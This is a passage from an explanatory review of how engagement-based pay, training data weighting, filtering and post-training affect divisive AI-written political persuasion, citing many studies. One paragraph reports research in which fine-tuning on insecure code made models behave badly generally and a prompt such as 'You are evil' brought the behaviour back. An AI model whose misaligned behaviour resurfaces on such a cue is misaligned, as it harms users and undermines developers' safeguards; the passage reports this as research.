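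A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number that was missing from the source, even a correct one. It counted as populist if it used charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". Because "fight for the people" names no opponent, the populism check is only a rough measure of divisive rhetoric. When El and Zou labelled 20 of the statements themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o about populism on 18.

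The simulated voters came from a dataset of short character descriptions, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter former actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populist language rose again for both models and both methods, by 14% to 25% in relative terms. But disinformation in the campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The increase in populist language is therefore the most reliable of these results.

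Simulated voters may also respond differently from real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of persuasive replies with people's and found that the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If GPT-4o-mini shares this bias, angry language swayed El and Zou's simulated voters less than it would sway real ones, and precise numbers may have swayed them more. El and Zou also point out that real people could check facts elsewhere and punish a candidate for making them up.

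The election was also unusual because voters chose between two statements written from the same biography, so no candidate from another party could benefit if an attack put people off. El and Zou compared the trained models with the original ones, not with copies trained on randomly chosen statements, so some of the change could have come from training a model on its own writing, whatever the audience preferred.

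In the study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with real people, rather than a simulated audience, to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. A language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, selecting replies for real changes of opinion raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Selection for simulated votes, by contrast, favoured more populist phrases. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure hostility, so the replies selected for changing opinions could also have been more divisive.

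### Whether AI makes people dislike the other side

Most researchers who measure affective polarization after people talk with AI are trying to reduce it. They often succeed, but not for long.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US adults discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured affective polarization as the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

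| Chatbot's role | Affective polarization, compared with an agreeing member of the person's own party |
|---|---|
| Agreeing member of the other party | −5.3 points |
| Disagreeing member of the person's own party | −3.1 points |
| Disagreeing member of the other party | −3.0 points |

The result for the disagreeing opponent is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. About a month later, none of the differences in affective polarization remained. The conversations did not change people's own opinions on the issues, so feelings toward a party can shift without persuasion.

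*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 partisans. In one, Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican later rated Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among those who talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. In a new sample followed up after a week, most of the effect had gone and the remainder was not statistically significant.

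The chatbot exaggerated Republicans' opposition to environmentally friendly products, but it still corrected the Democrats' misperceptions because they had imagined even stronger opposition. On a five-point scale of support for these products, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the chatbot scored 3.1. Lira Luttges and colleagues warn that a chatbot that gave a more distorted picture of the other party could reinforce people's misperceptions. A model whose training text about Republicans came mainly from angry Democrats' posts might do this.

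Some results were null or mixed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 US participants either argued with a chatbot or wrote an essay alone. Overall, the chatbot was no better than the essay at reducing affective polarization. However, only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner, so their study comes closest of these to testing tone. Some chatbots debated to win and others discussed the issue cooperatively. When people defended their own view, affective polarization fell with both kinds of chatbot, with no significant difference between them. When people had to argue against their own view, it fell about a quarter of a standard deviation less after a debate than after a discussion. So a chatbot that argues hard, which is different from insulting the other side,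 can reduce hostility or at least not increase it.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but their policy positions did not change.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether flattery from a chatbot, another possible source of division, pushes people further toward what they already think. Among their 1,500 participants, flattering advice instead brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The experiment concerned decisions, though, not feelings about political parties.

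These studies don't show that a hostile chatbot would be harmless, because Kim and colleagues told their chatbots to stay civil and the others used chatbots to inform, discuss or help. The best evidence that hostile text worsens feelings involves human writing. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's angrier, algorithm-ranked feed left people feeling worse about the other side.

A direct test would give people AI messages of the same length containing the same facts, with half also blaming an opposing party. Researchers could measure changes in opinion, reposts and warmth toward that party in the same experiment, and again after a month.

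### Inheriting a style or learning it to win

A model could become divisive by imitating divisive text in its training data, or because someone trains or prompts it to win attention. The evidence is better for the second explanation.

The evidence for imitation comes mostly from small models. Neither Hu and colleagues' experiment on partisan tweets nor the Brain Rot experiment tested persuasive messages. El and Zou started with models that had already been through post-training, but changed what they were rewarded for, and found more populist language in the campaign statements the models wrote. The increase was small, but it occurred in all eight comparisons across two models, two methods and two audiences.

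Training a model on successful examples can also be less effective than selecting the best of its replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. The models did improve significantly when a reward model chose between their replies. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A campaign with a modest budget could do the same with a model it downloads. By contrast, OpenAI refused when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on their election task through its service.

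Imitation may still explain more of the populist language than El and Zou's training does. Before they trained the models, 23% to 27% of the campaign statements already contained populist language, about nine-tenths of the share after training. It is unclear whether the models learned that language in pretraining or post-training, or copied it from the candidates' biographies, one of which says the candidate will "fight for the conservative principles" behind his career.

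An inherited style should also make training for attention faster, because selection can only reward what a model already writes. Suppose a model writes two messages each time, an audience picks one, and training makes the model reproduce the mix of winners exactly. Then:

divisive share after training = p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of messages that are divisive before training, and w is the chance that a divisive message beats a non-divisive one. The first term covers pairs in which both messages are divisive, and the second covers mixed pairs that the divisive message wins.

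If w is 60%, a model that starts with 25% divisive messages reaches 28.8% after one round, a rise similar to the one El and Zou found for Qwen. A model that starts with 1% reaches only 1.2% and needs 19 rounds to pass 25%. A divisive corpus would therefore reduce the number of rounds needed to reach a given share of divisive messages, but with enough rounds a model could reach that share without one.

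Nobody has trained one copy of a model on divisive posts and another on neutral ones, then rewarded both for winning attention. The result could differ from what the formula predicts. In the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress later, but such exposure might also make toxicity easier to amplify if later training rewarded it.

Selection does not require training a model. A creator can publish several AI-written versions of a post and ask the AI for more like the one that earned the most. Törnberg's rewriting test was a simple version of this. If divisive versions earn more, engagement-based pay can make AI-written persuasion more divisive even when no paid writer's text enters a training corpus.

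## Whether data weighting can correct the bias

If a model learns divisive rhetoric from its training data, a developer can give the divisive text less weight. This could reduce the share of divisive writing in the model's initial training, but it would not stop anyone from later training or prompting the model to win attention. Weighting works only if the developer can find the divisive text and has enough other writing on the same subjects.

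### What a weight does

In ordinary pretraining, every token counts equally toward the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. With data weighting, training reduces a weighted average:

weighted loss = sum of (weight × loss) over all the text ÷ sum of the weights

Showing the model some documents more often than others has the same effect on average. A document with a weight of 0.25 then appears a quarter as often as one with a weight of 1.

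To move a corpus from its actual make-up to a chosen one, the developer gives each kind of text an importance weight:

importance weight = target share ÷ actual share

If 20% of the tokens are divisive and the developer wants 10%, divisive text gets a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and everything else gets 90 ÷ 80 = 1.125.

In the first section's example, 100 hostile posts raised the probability of "destroy" after "the other party wants to" from 5% to about 14%. If each hostile post has a weight of 0.25, the 100 posts count as 25, and the probability rises only to 75 ÷ 1,025, or 7.3%.

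Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times, always in divisive posts, and "destroy" follows it 400 times. Giving those posts a weight of 0.25 reduces the counts to 250 and 100, but the probability that "destroy" comes next is still 40%. Weighting therefore makes a model less likely to produce hostile text after a neutral opening, but does much less once the prompt already reads like a hostile post.

The effect of weighting can also fade during training. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights influence a deep network early on but matter less with each pass over the data, if the network can fit all of it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained this mathematically. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that penalizing large parameter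 values restores some of the effect.

This work concerned networks that sort examples into classes. A language model in pretraining sees most documents only once or a few times, so the effect of weighting the data has less time to fade. The risk of fading is probably greater in continual pretraining, if a developer repeats a small set of posts many times.

### What labelling errors cost

Suppose a corpus has 100 equally long documents, 20 of them divisive, and divisive text gets a weight of 0.25. With perfect labels, the 20 documents count as 5, and their share falls from 20% to 5 ÷ 85, or 5.9%.

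Now suppose a classifier catches 80% of the divisive documents and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 16 divisive documents and 8 harmless ones:

divisive share = (16 × 0.25 + 4) ÷ (24 × 0.25 + 76) = 8 ÷ 82 = 9.8%

Half of what remains comes from the four documents the classifier missed. Dropping everything it flagged would leave 76 documents, of which those four would make up 5.3%, and would discard a tenth of the harmless text.

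Uneven weights also reduce how much the model can learn from the corpus. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With perfect labels, this is 85² ÷ (80 + 20 × 0.0625), or about 89 documents.

| Method | Divisive share | Effective sample size |
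|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 20% | 100 |
| Weight of 0.25, perfect labels | 5.9% | 89 |
| Weight of 0.25, imperfect classifier | 9.8% | 87 |
| Drop everything the classifier flags | 5.3% | 76 |

False alarms matter more when divisive text is rare. If 1% of a corpus is divisive, the same classifier flags about 12 harmless documents for every divisive one. Only about 6% of the documents that Ceron and colleagues sampled from Olmo 3's pretraining data leaned left or right. A developer would therefore do better to sort documents by topic first and run the classifier only on the political ones.

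### Filtering with a classifier

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes how to build such a filter for harmful text:

1. Score a sample of documents for safety, in this case 600,000 of them.
2. Train a small, cheap classifier on the scores, and have a language model score documents with the same instructions.
3. Keep whichever of the two scores is worse, which catches more unsafe text but also causes more false alarms.
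4. Adjust the cut-off repeatedly to avoid losing too much informative text.

Other developers remove a fixed share of pages. *Apertus* (2025), which introduced an open multilingual model, scored web pages in nine languages for toxicity and removed the most toxic 5% in each. This makes the loss of text predictable, but it removes the same share from a language whose pages are mostly polite as from one full of abuse.

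In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, including word lists, lists of banned sites and toxicity classifiers. None of the eight specifically targets divisive rhetoric. Many developers also release too little information for outsiders to reproduce their filters.

A developer could instead collect examples of calm political writing and keep the pages that most resemble them, as quality classifiers do with examples of good text. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers improve models mainly by removing the worst pages, and that the pages they keep are not especially close to the examples. Filtering with calm examples might therefore remove rants without making the rest of the corpus much calmer.

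### Reweighting by source

It is cheaper to weight whole sources than to judge each document. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, introduced an influential way to choose the weights automatically:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mix of sources.
2. Train a second small model, and keep moving weight toward the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most.
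3. Average the weights over this second run and use them to train the large model.

On The Pile, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Xie and colleagues also applied it to a Google dataset, starting with equal weights. After three rounds, it gave forums a weight of 4%, news 2% and conversations 22%. These weights reflect prediction error and do not measure how hostile each source is.

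The chosen weights can also depend on the size of the small model. A model with 280 million parameters put most of the weight on general web text, while one with a billion gave the largest increase to OpenWebText2, the collection of pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. An automatic method can thus favour engagement-selected text without using engagement data. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) adds that *DoReMi*'s weights can vary widely during training.

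To choose a data mix, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mix. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss and used it to train a larger model. The predicted ranking of mixes had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for models a thousand times larger.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) refined this approach for Olmo 3 in *Olmix*. They found that models with 1 million parameters, the size used in *RegMix*, gave unreliable results and that at least 15 million parameters were needed. The number of test runs must grow in proportion to the number of sources. Their method also limits how often training can repeat scarce text.

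*LinMix* (2026) divides the web more finely than earlier work, using up to 288 combinations of topic and format. This could let a developer reduce political comment threads while keeping political reference pages.

All of these methods optimise general performance. To target divisiveness instead, a developer could measure how well each small model predicts calm political arguments compared with divisive ones, since very small models cannot write a usable campaign message to score. The developer would then have to check that this measure predicts what a large model writes.

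### Labelling text instead of removing it

A third approach keeps the divisive text but labels it, so that the model learns the style as something that goes with the label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the reasoning with a formula. A model without labels has to infer from the context what kind of source it is reading:

probability of next token = sum over sources of (probability of the token in that source × probability of that source, given the context)

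Suppose "destroy" has a 10% chance of coming next in a hostile thread and a 1% chance elsewhere. If the context suggests a 30% chance of a hostile thread, the model gives "destroy" a probability of 3.7%. After a few more angry sentences, the chance of a hostile thread might rise to 90%, which raises the probability of "destroy" to 9.1%. If the text is labeled as not coming from a hostile thread, the probability is 1%.

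*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of training text, depending on its score, and asked for "good" text when using the model. Google added toxicity markers to part of PaLM 2's training data, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024).

Web addresses are easier labels to collect because crawlers already record them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. When a prompt began with Wikipedia's address, the resulting model was several times less likely to produce toxic output than an ordinary model prompted without an address. It also matched an ordinary model's performance with a third less training data.

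Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the performance gains from that exact recipe, but found that full web addresses speed up training when mixed in throughout. Labels for topic and format did not, though they helped steer what the model wrote. Some developers already use such labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each text, to try to make learning more efficient.

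Most people will use a model without typing a label, so its default behaviour matters most. Gao and colleagues use ordinary, unlabelled text for the last 10% of training. If 20% of that text is divisive, the model again learns that unlabelled text is often divisive. A developer who wants non-divisive output by default would have to label the divisive text and keep it out of the unlabelled part, which requires the same classifier as filtering.

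A model that learns a style under a label can also still produce it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general, while a system prompt described the model as malicious and evil. Without that prompt, the trained models rarely behaved badly. But the prompt "You are evil" brought the behaviour back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Similarly, a request to "fire up our base" might bring out divisive rhetoric in a model that had learned it under a label.

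Castillo and colleagues try to make labels harder to override by feeding them to the model through a separate input that the text cannot change. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept following its labels under adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods on similar models. They trained it on educational web pages, so it is unclear how well the method would control partisan rhetoric.

### Finding text that payment has shaped

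To correct for payment schemes in particular, a developer would have to know which text the schemes changed. A crawled page comes with its address and crawl date, but seldom with a view count and almost never with the author's contract, so the developer would have to rely on indirect signs.

A page's web address identifies its publisher, so a developer could list sites known to pay by traffic and weight their text differently. But a site can pay its writers in different ways. The Kenyan news site published both writers paid per click and writers paid a fixed fee, and a single weight for the whole site would apply equally to both groups' work.

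Weighting by date seems more promising for X, where payments began in July 2023, but it could still affect many posts that payment hasn't changed. Suppose paid creators write 5% of later posts and payment has changed a tenth of those, or one later post in 200. Lowering the weight of everything posted after July 2023 would then affect 199 unchanged posts for each changed one. It would also give recent events less weight in the corpus. Dates are less reliable on the open web, where a crawl may happen years after someone wrote the page.

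Likes and reposts, which are available to platforms and in some research datasets, show which posts succeeded, regardless of who wrote them or why. They are also a poor guide to style. In the data for Xing and colleagues' "Brain Rot" experiment, neither length nor popularity correlated above 0.36 with a language model's judgment of whether a post was junk. Törnberg found that the X posts with the highest predicted returns were less toxic than the typical post, so giving popular posts less weight could raise the average toxicity of a corpus.

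The remaining option is to judge the writing itself. Researchers could train a classifier to tell the Kenyan site's pay-per-click articles from its fixed-fee ones, then use it on other sites. But the pay-per-click articles were about twice as likely to be about politics. Given equal numbers of each type, a classifier that labeled every political article "pay-per-click" would be right about two-thirds of the time on those articles without learning anything about how payment changes style. Using its labels to weight training data would then reduce the weight of political news from every site.

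A developer who only wants a less divisive model does not need to know who was paid, because divisive text teaches a model the same style whether it comes from a paid creator or an unpaid activist, and a careful article by a paid writer does no harm. Payment data is needed to work out how much of the problem a payment scheme caused, which matters more to platforms and regulators than to a developer choosing data weights.

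### When there is little calm writing to use

Weighting can only change the proportions of text that already exists. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 posts about a bitter local dispute and only 20 are calm. To make calm posts half of the total, each calm post needs a weight of 25 and each of the others a weight of about 0.51. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 78, and much of what the model learns about the dispute comes from those 20 posts, along with their mistakes and quirks.

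Repetition also has limits. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models could be trained on the same text up to four times with almost no loss of performance. Training on the 20 calm posts four times and the others once raises the calm posts' share to only 7.5%. To reach half without more repetition, the developer would have to discard 900 of the other 980 posts, losing most of what the corpus contains about the dispute.

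Lowering the weight of the whole subject avoids the repetition, but nearly all the text the model trains on about the dispute would still be hostile. To write about it calmly, the model would have to use a style learned from other subjects. Models do generalise style, so this may work for familiar kinds of argument, but nobody seems to have tested how far that generalisation extends.

Instead of reweighting existing text, a developer could add new text by paying people to write calm arguments or having a language model rewrite hostile posts. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote harmful text this way, according to Castillo and colleagues. Rewriting can remove an insult and keep the original claim, but it cannot supply evidence that the author never gave. The new text also picks up patterns from the model that rewrote it.

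### What tests of filtering have found

Most tests concern toxicity, which is easier to score than divisiveness. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic documents made a model less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality made the model more toxic. If divisive rhetoric works the same way, a model trained without it would be worse at finding it in other text, including the next model's training data.

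Li and colleagues found that training on more 4chan posts made the model steadily better at detecting toxicity, and that a moderate amount also improved its general knowledge. They also tested corrections other than preference training, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for prompts about minority groups.

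| Correction | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model ended up less toxic after every correction, though training on example answers made little difference. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The best share of 4chan posts was around 10% to 15%, but the models had a billion parameters and little training data, so the figure may not hold for larger ones.

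For comparison, Li and colleagues labelled each training text as toxic or non-toxic and asked the model for non-toxic output. Toxicity on the same prompts was only 19.0. On a second set of prompts, which did not focus on minority groups, it was 30.1, barely below the 31.2 of the clean model without labels. A developer who tested labelling only on the first set would have greatly overestimated its effect.

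Early filters for training text relied on word lists. *Toxicity of the Commons* describes audits which found that a list meant to block pornography also removed text by and about gay and transgender people and text in African American English. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies from 2021 in which the removal of toxic training text marginalised dialects and mentions of minorities.

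Newer classifiers have not solved this. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. However, the program they used to identify African American Language makes many mistakes. In a separate check of another corpus, human annotators found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts the program had selected. Some of the gap could therefore come from wrongly identified pages, such as lists of rap artists.

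Filters differ greatly in how much text they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven of them to sentences that named a person. Perspective removed about 0.1% of the sentences, while a quality filter based on web pages upvoted on Reddit removed 45% of those naming Western men and 33% of those naming Western women. The toxicity classifiers and word lists mostly removed a larger share of sentences about women, but the two quality filters removed a larger share of those about men.

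*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One test sentence was an accusation that the Democratic Party used asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged this clear case of divisive rhetoric, but none of the four filters did.

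Two annotators also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not show how often filters go wrong in ordinary use. The annotators wanted to keep 54 sentences to avoid losing a political viewpoint, and to remove 17 because of politically slanted framing. Existing toxicity filters would thus miss much divisive rhetoric, and a stricter filter would remove opinions that some people think models should be trained on.

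### Weighting compared with post-training

In the most relevant test of filtering, Hu and colleagues kept GPT-2 from learning the bias in partisan tweets only when they removed all of the biased sentences, not just half. If larger models respond the same way, halving the weight of divisive text may achieve very little. Even a classifier that catches 80% of it might leave much of the bias in place.

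Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for style. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that removing a whole scientific field from the training data can build lasting safeguards into a model, while removing text that shows a tendency such as toxicity does not. If virology papers are removed, the missing facts are hard for a model to work out. Divisive rhetoric is easier to reconstruct because the remaining text still covers the parties, their disputes and the words for blame, which a model can combine.

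Image generators show a similar limit. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images, apparently by combining parts of safe ones. Later fine-tuning on only safe images made every model produce more unsafe ones. These results may not carry over to text, but they are a reason to test the finished model as well as its corpus.

Post-training uses roughly 1% of training tokens, by Castillo and colleagues' estimate, so a developer can try several versions and compare the persuasive messages each one produces. Changing the pretraining mix, by contrast, means repeating an expensive run, and the change is less effective when made later in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety measures helped most when they began at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

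Post-training can leave the learned style in place, and a user may be able to bring it back. It can also add its own bias, since example answers can be more politically lopsided than the corpus, as Olmo 3's were. A developer who balanced the corpus and then trained on such answers could lose much of the benefit.

Neither approach protects a model that someone later rewards for winning attention. Suppose a divisive message beats a calm one 60% of the time, and the model starts with 9.8% divisive messages, the share left by the imperfect classifier. Under the previous section's formula, that share passes 20% after five rounds of selection, so the weighting would only briefly delay the increase.

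Many developers adjust both the pretraining data and the post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, then training a separate safety model and merging its behaviour with that of a more capable one. For divisive persuasion, post-training seems like the better place to start, because it acts directly on the messages people will read. Weighting is most worthwhile when a company continues pretraining on recent social media posts, since divisive text can then make up a large part of the training data.

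### Who chooses the target

Importance weighting requires a target share for each kind of text, and no neutral target exists for political speech. If payment schemes bias the text, the most direct choice is the mix of writing from before a scheme began. For X, that mix would still include a good deal of hostility, which Milli and colleagues found even in chronological feeds five months before the first payments.

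A developer could weight the data so that left-leaning and right-leaning text count equally. By Ceron and colleagues' counts, right-leaning documents in Olmo 3's main pretraining data would need 1.77 times the weight of left-leaning ones. This would balance opinions but not make the corpus calmer. If the upweighted documents were the more hostile ones, the corpus would become more divisive.

Another option is to remove divisive text from both sides by the same standard. Suppose each side has 100 documents, and 30 are divisive on the first side and 10 on the second. Removing them leaves 70 documents on the first side and 90 on the second. This changes the balance of opinion, and restoring it would mean giving the first side's remaining documents more weight.

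Errors in the classifier can produce the same imbalance even when the two sides are equally divisive. The political-leaning classifier that Ceron and colleagues used detected 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. If a filter for divisive rhetoric had the same detection rates, it would miss 25 of every 100 divisive articles from the right and 41 of every 100 from the left. Developers should therefore measure a filter's miss rate for each side before using it.

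Asking the public to choose the target would not easily settle the matter either. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed objected mainly to attacks on their own side, so a panel drawn mostly from one party would probably choose a target that tolerates attacks on the other. A mixed panel could require agreement across parties before reducing a text's weight, but might then leave full weight on attacks that only the attacked side recognises.

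The developer usually makes the choice and rarely explains it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues propose that developers publish how often their filters flag text about different identity groups. If developers also published similar figures for political viewpoints, their target shares and a sample of the removed text, people on each side could check whether a filter had removed their opponents' insults or their own arguments.

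## Changing what platforms pay for

Data weighting deals with divisive text after people have written it. A platform could act earlier by changing what it pays for, which would affect what people read as well as what models learn. But most payment rules that platforms have tried or researchers have proposed target other problems, such as copying, falsehood and spam.

### X's payments for original content

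X replaced revenue sharing with Original Content Rewards on September 8, 2026. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the old incentives had become "misaligned" because some creators earned money by reusing other people's content (Pavithran, *Elon Musk’s X Ends Creator Revenue Sharing*). She said the aim now was "quality over quantity" (Digiday, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*).

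Under X's rules, an applicant needs a paid subscription and 500 verified followers. The applicant's posts, excluding replies, must also have had 500,000 impressions from verified users on the Home timeline over the previous 90 days. Political and government organizations cannot join, and X can reject people who meet every requirement.

X pays for an impression when a Premium subscriber sees at least half of a post on the Home timeline, and it counts each subscriber once per post. A subscriber who returns ten times to follow an argument therefore earns the creator no more than one who scrolls past. Pavithran reported that payouts would also depend on "meaningful engagement and conversation", but only impressions appear in X's rules. If conversation does count, creators can again earn money directly by provoking replies.

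In its rules, X defines original content as work that creators made themselves and that reflects their own "voice, perspective, or expertise". X does not pay for copies, slightly altered copies or compilations that add little. It also excludes misleading posts, posts with a helpful Community Note, posts about how to earn more on X, and anything "created or posted using automated means". The last exclusion could cover AI-written posts, but X does not explain in the rules how it would recognise text pasted from a chatbot.

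Original writing can still be divisive. A post saying "Their party has spent thirty years emptying your pockets" qualifies if the creator wrote it, and X explicitly welcomes commentary on the news. The rules forbid "abusive content", but this sentence isn't abusive.

The new rules could even make some accounts more divisive. An account that used to copy headlines must now add its own view, and blaming someone is a quick way to do that. In Törnberg's rewriting test, the versions with the highest predicted engagement tended to add a speaker, a group or an opponent. It is not known whether former aggregators on X have reacted this way.

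Paying for originality may also put more paid writing into training data. If 1,000 accounts copy the same long post, deduplication can reduce the copies to one, but all 1,000 posts can remain in the corpus if each account writes its own.

X does not appear to have published any data on how posts or payouts have changed since the launch. *X launches new bonus program for video creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a bonus that X added in November for invited creators who post 15 original short videos on 15 different days within about a month. The bonus does not depend on attention, so an inflammatory video earns no more of it than a dull one. But it rewards frequent posting and speeds creators' entry into the main program, where views determine what they earn.

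### What a penalty for divisiveness would need

A platform could also pay less per view for divisive posts. Suppose these posts get 20% more paid views than comparable posts. If a classifier identified them without error, cutting their pay per view by 17% would remove the earnings advantage, since 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1.

A real classifier makes mistakes. The one in the data weighting example caught 80% of divisive documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If the platform cuts pay for every flagged post, average earnings relative to an ordinary post are:

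divisive posts = 1.2 × (1 − 0.8 × cut)

other posts = 1 − 0.1 × cut

The two are equal when the cut is about 23%. A fairly inaccurate classifier could therefore remove the financial advantage, but it would also cut pay for a tenth of harmless posts. The calculation assumes that writers do not learn which phrasings escape the classifier, though they would have a reason to try. If the classifier missed more attacks from one party, that party's writers would keep more of their advantage.

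### Paying people to correct falsehoods

Weibo has paid users to correct other people's posts since May 7, 2025. A correction can earn between 5 and 50 yuan if Weibo's reviewers approve it, however few people see it. Only the first approved correction of each post earns money, and each account can earn from at most three corrections a day. Weibo can also give correctors some of the misleading post's advertising revenue.

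*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* compares the 90 days before and after the payments began. The researchers projected the earlier trends forward to estimate what would have happened without the payments.

| Daily average | Before | After | Expected without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections posted | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
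| Corrections visible on the original post | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

People posted more than twice as many corrections as expected, with no sign of lower quality. But the number that readers could see beside the original post did not clearly increase, and each correction drew less engagement than expected.

These estimates depend on the projections because Weibo offered the payments to everyone at once, which left no unpaid group for comparison. A language model rated the corrections on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency. None of these ratings directly measures whether a correction blamed an opposing group.

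The fixed range of payments encourages contributors to correct errors that are easy to disprove. One contributor said that a correction took at least three to five times as long as an ordinary post, and users complained that others profited from copied or low-effort corrections. From 2023 to 2026, the most active 10% of contributors wrote 76% of the corrections, so a corpus of these corrections would mostly reflect the style of about a thousand people.

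Some users described corrections as a "weapon" against opposing camps, and one contributor reported thousands of hostile comments. Misuse made up 11% of the public discussion about the feature both before and after the payments began, so there is no sign that money made it worse. But on average, 63% of the comments on the corrections with the most engagement were toxic, compared with 9% for those with the least. A crawler that collected a popular correction could also collect its toxic comments.

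### Rewarding people for sharing true posts

Weibo's payments went to people who wrote corrections. Kapoor, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Does incentivization promote sharing “true” content online?*, tested rewards for people who only choose what to share. Over three days, 908 people in India saw 25 posts on a mock social network. On the first day, they saw five posts and earned nothing for sharing them.

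On the next two days, participants saw ten posts a day. A randomly chosen half gained 10 rupees for sharing a true post and lost 4 for sharing a false one. The others gained 100 simulated followers for sharing a true post and lost 40 for sharing a false one. "Plausible" and "implausible" posts were true and false claims worded as probabilities, and "wholesome" posts were cheerful stories that earned nothing.

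Kapoor and colleagues report a very large increase in the number of true posts shared, from 0.55 to 2.52 per person. But participants saw four times as many posts on the days with rewards. If each kind of post appeared equally often, the shares were:

| Kind of post | Shared without rewards | Shared with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 63% |
| Plausible | 49% | 61% |
| False | 29% | 29% |
| Implausible | 30% | 29% |
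| Wholesome | 59% | 61% |

The real increase was therefore about 8 to 12 percentage points for accurate posts, with almost no change for inaccurate ones. Some of the increase could come from practice, because the later days had no unrewarded group for comparison. Money and followers had similar effects in the main comparisons, so a platform might get the same result without paying cash. However, the followers were imaginary and the payments were small.

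The size of the penalty may explain why people kept sharing false posts. If a participant thinks a post has a probability p of being true:

expected gain from sharing = 10 × p − 4 × (1 − p)

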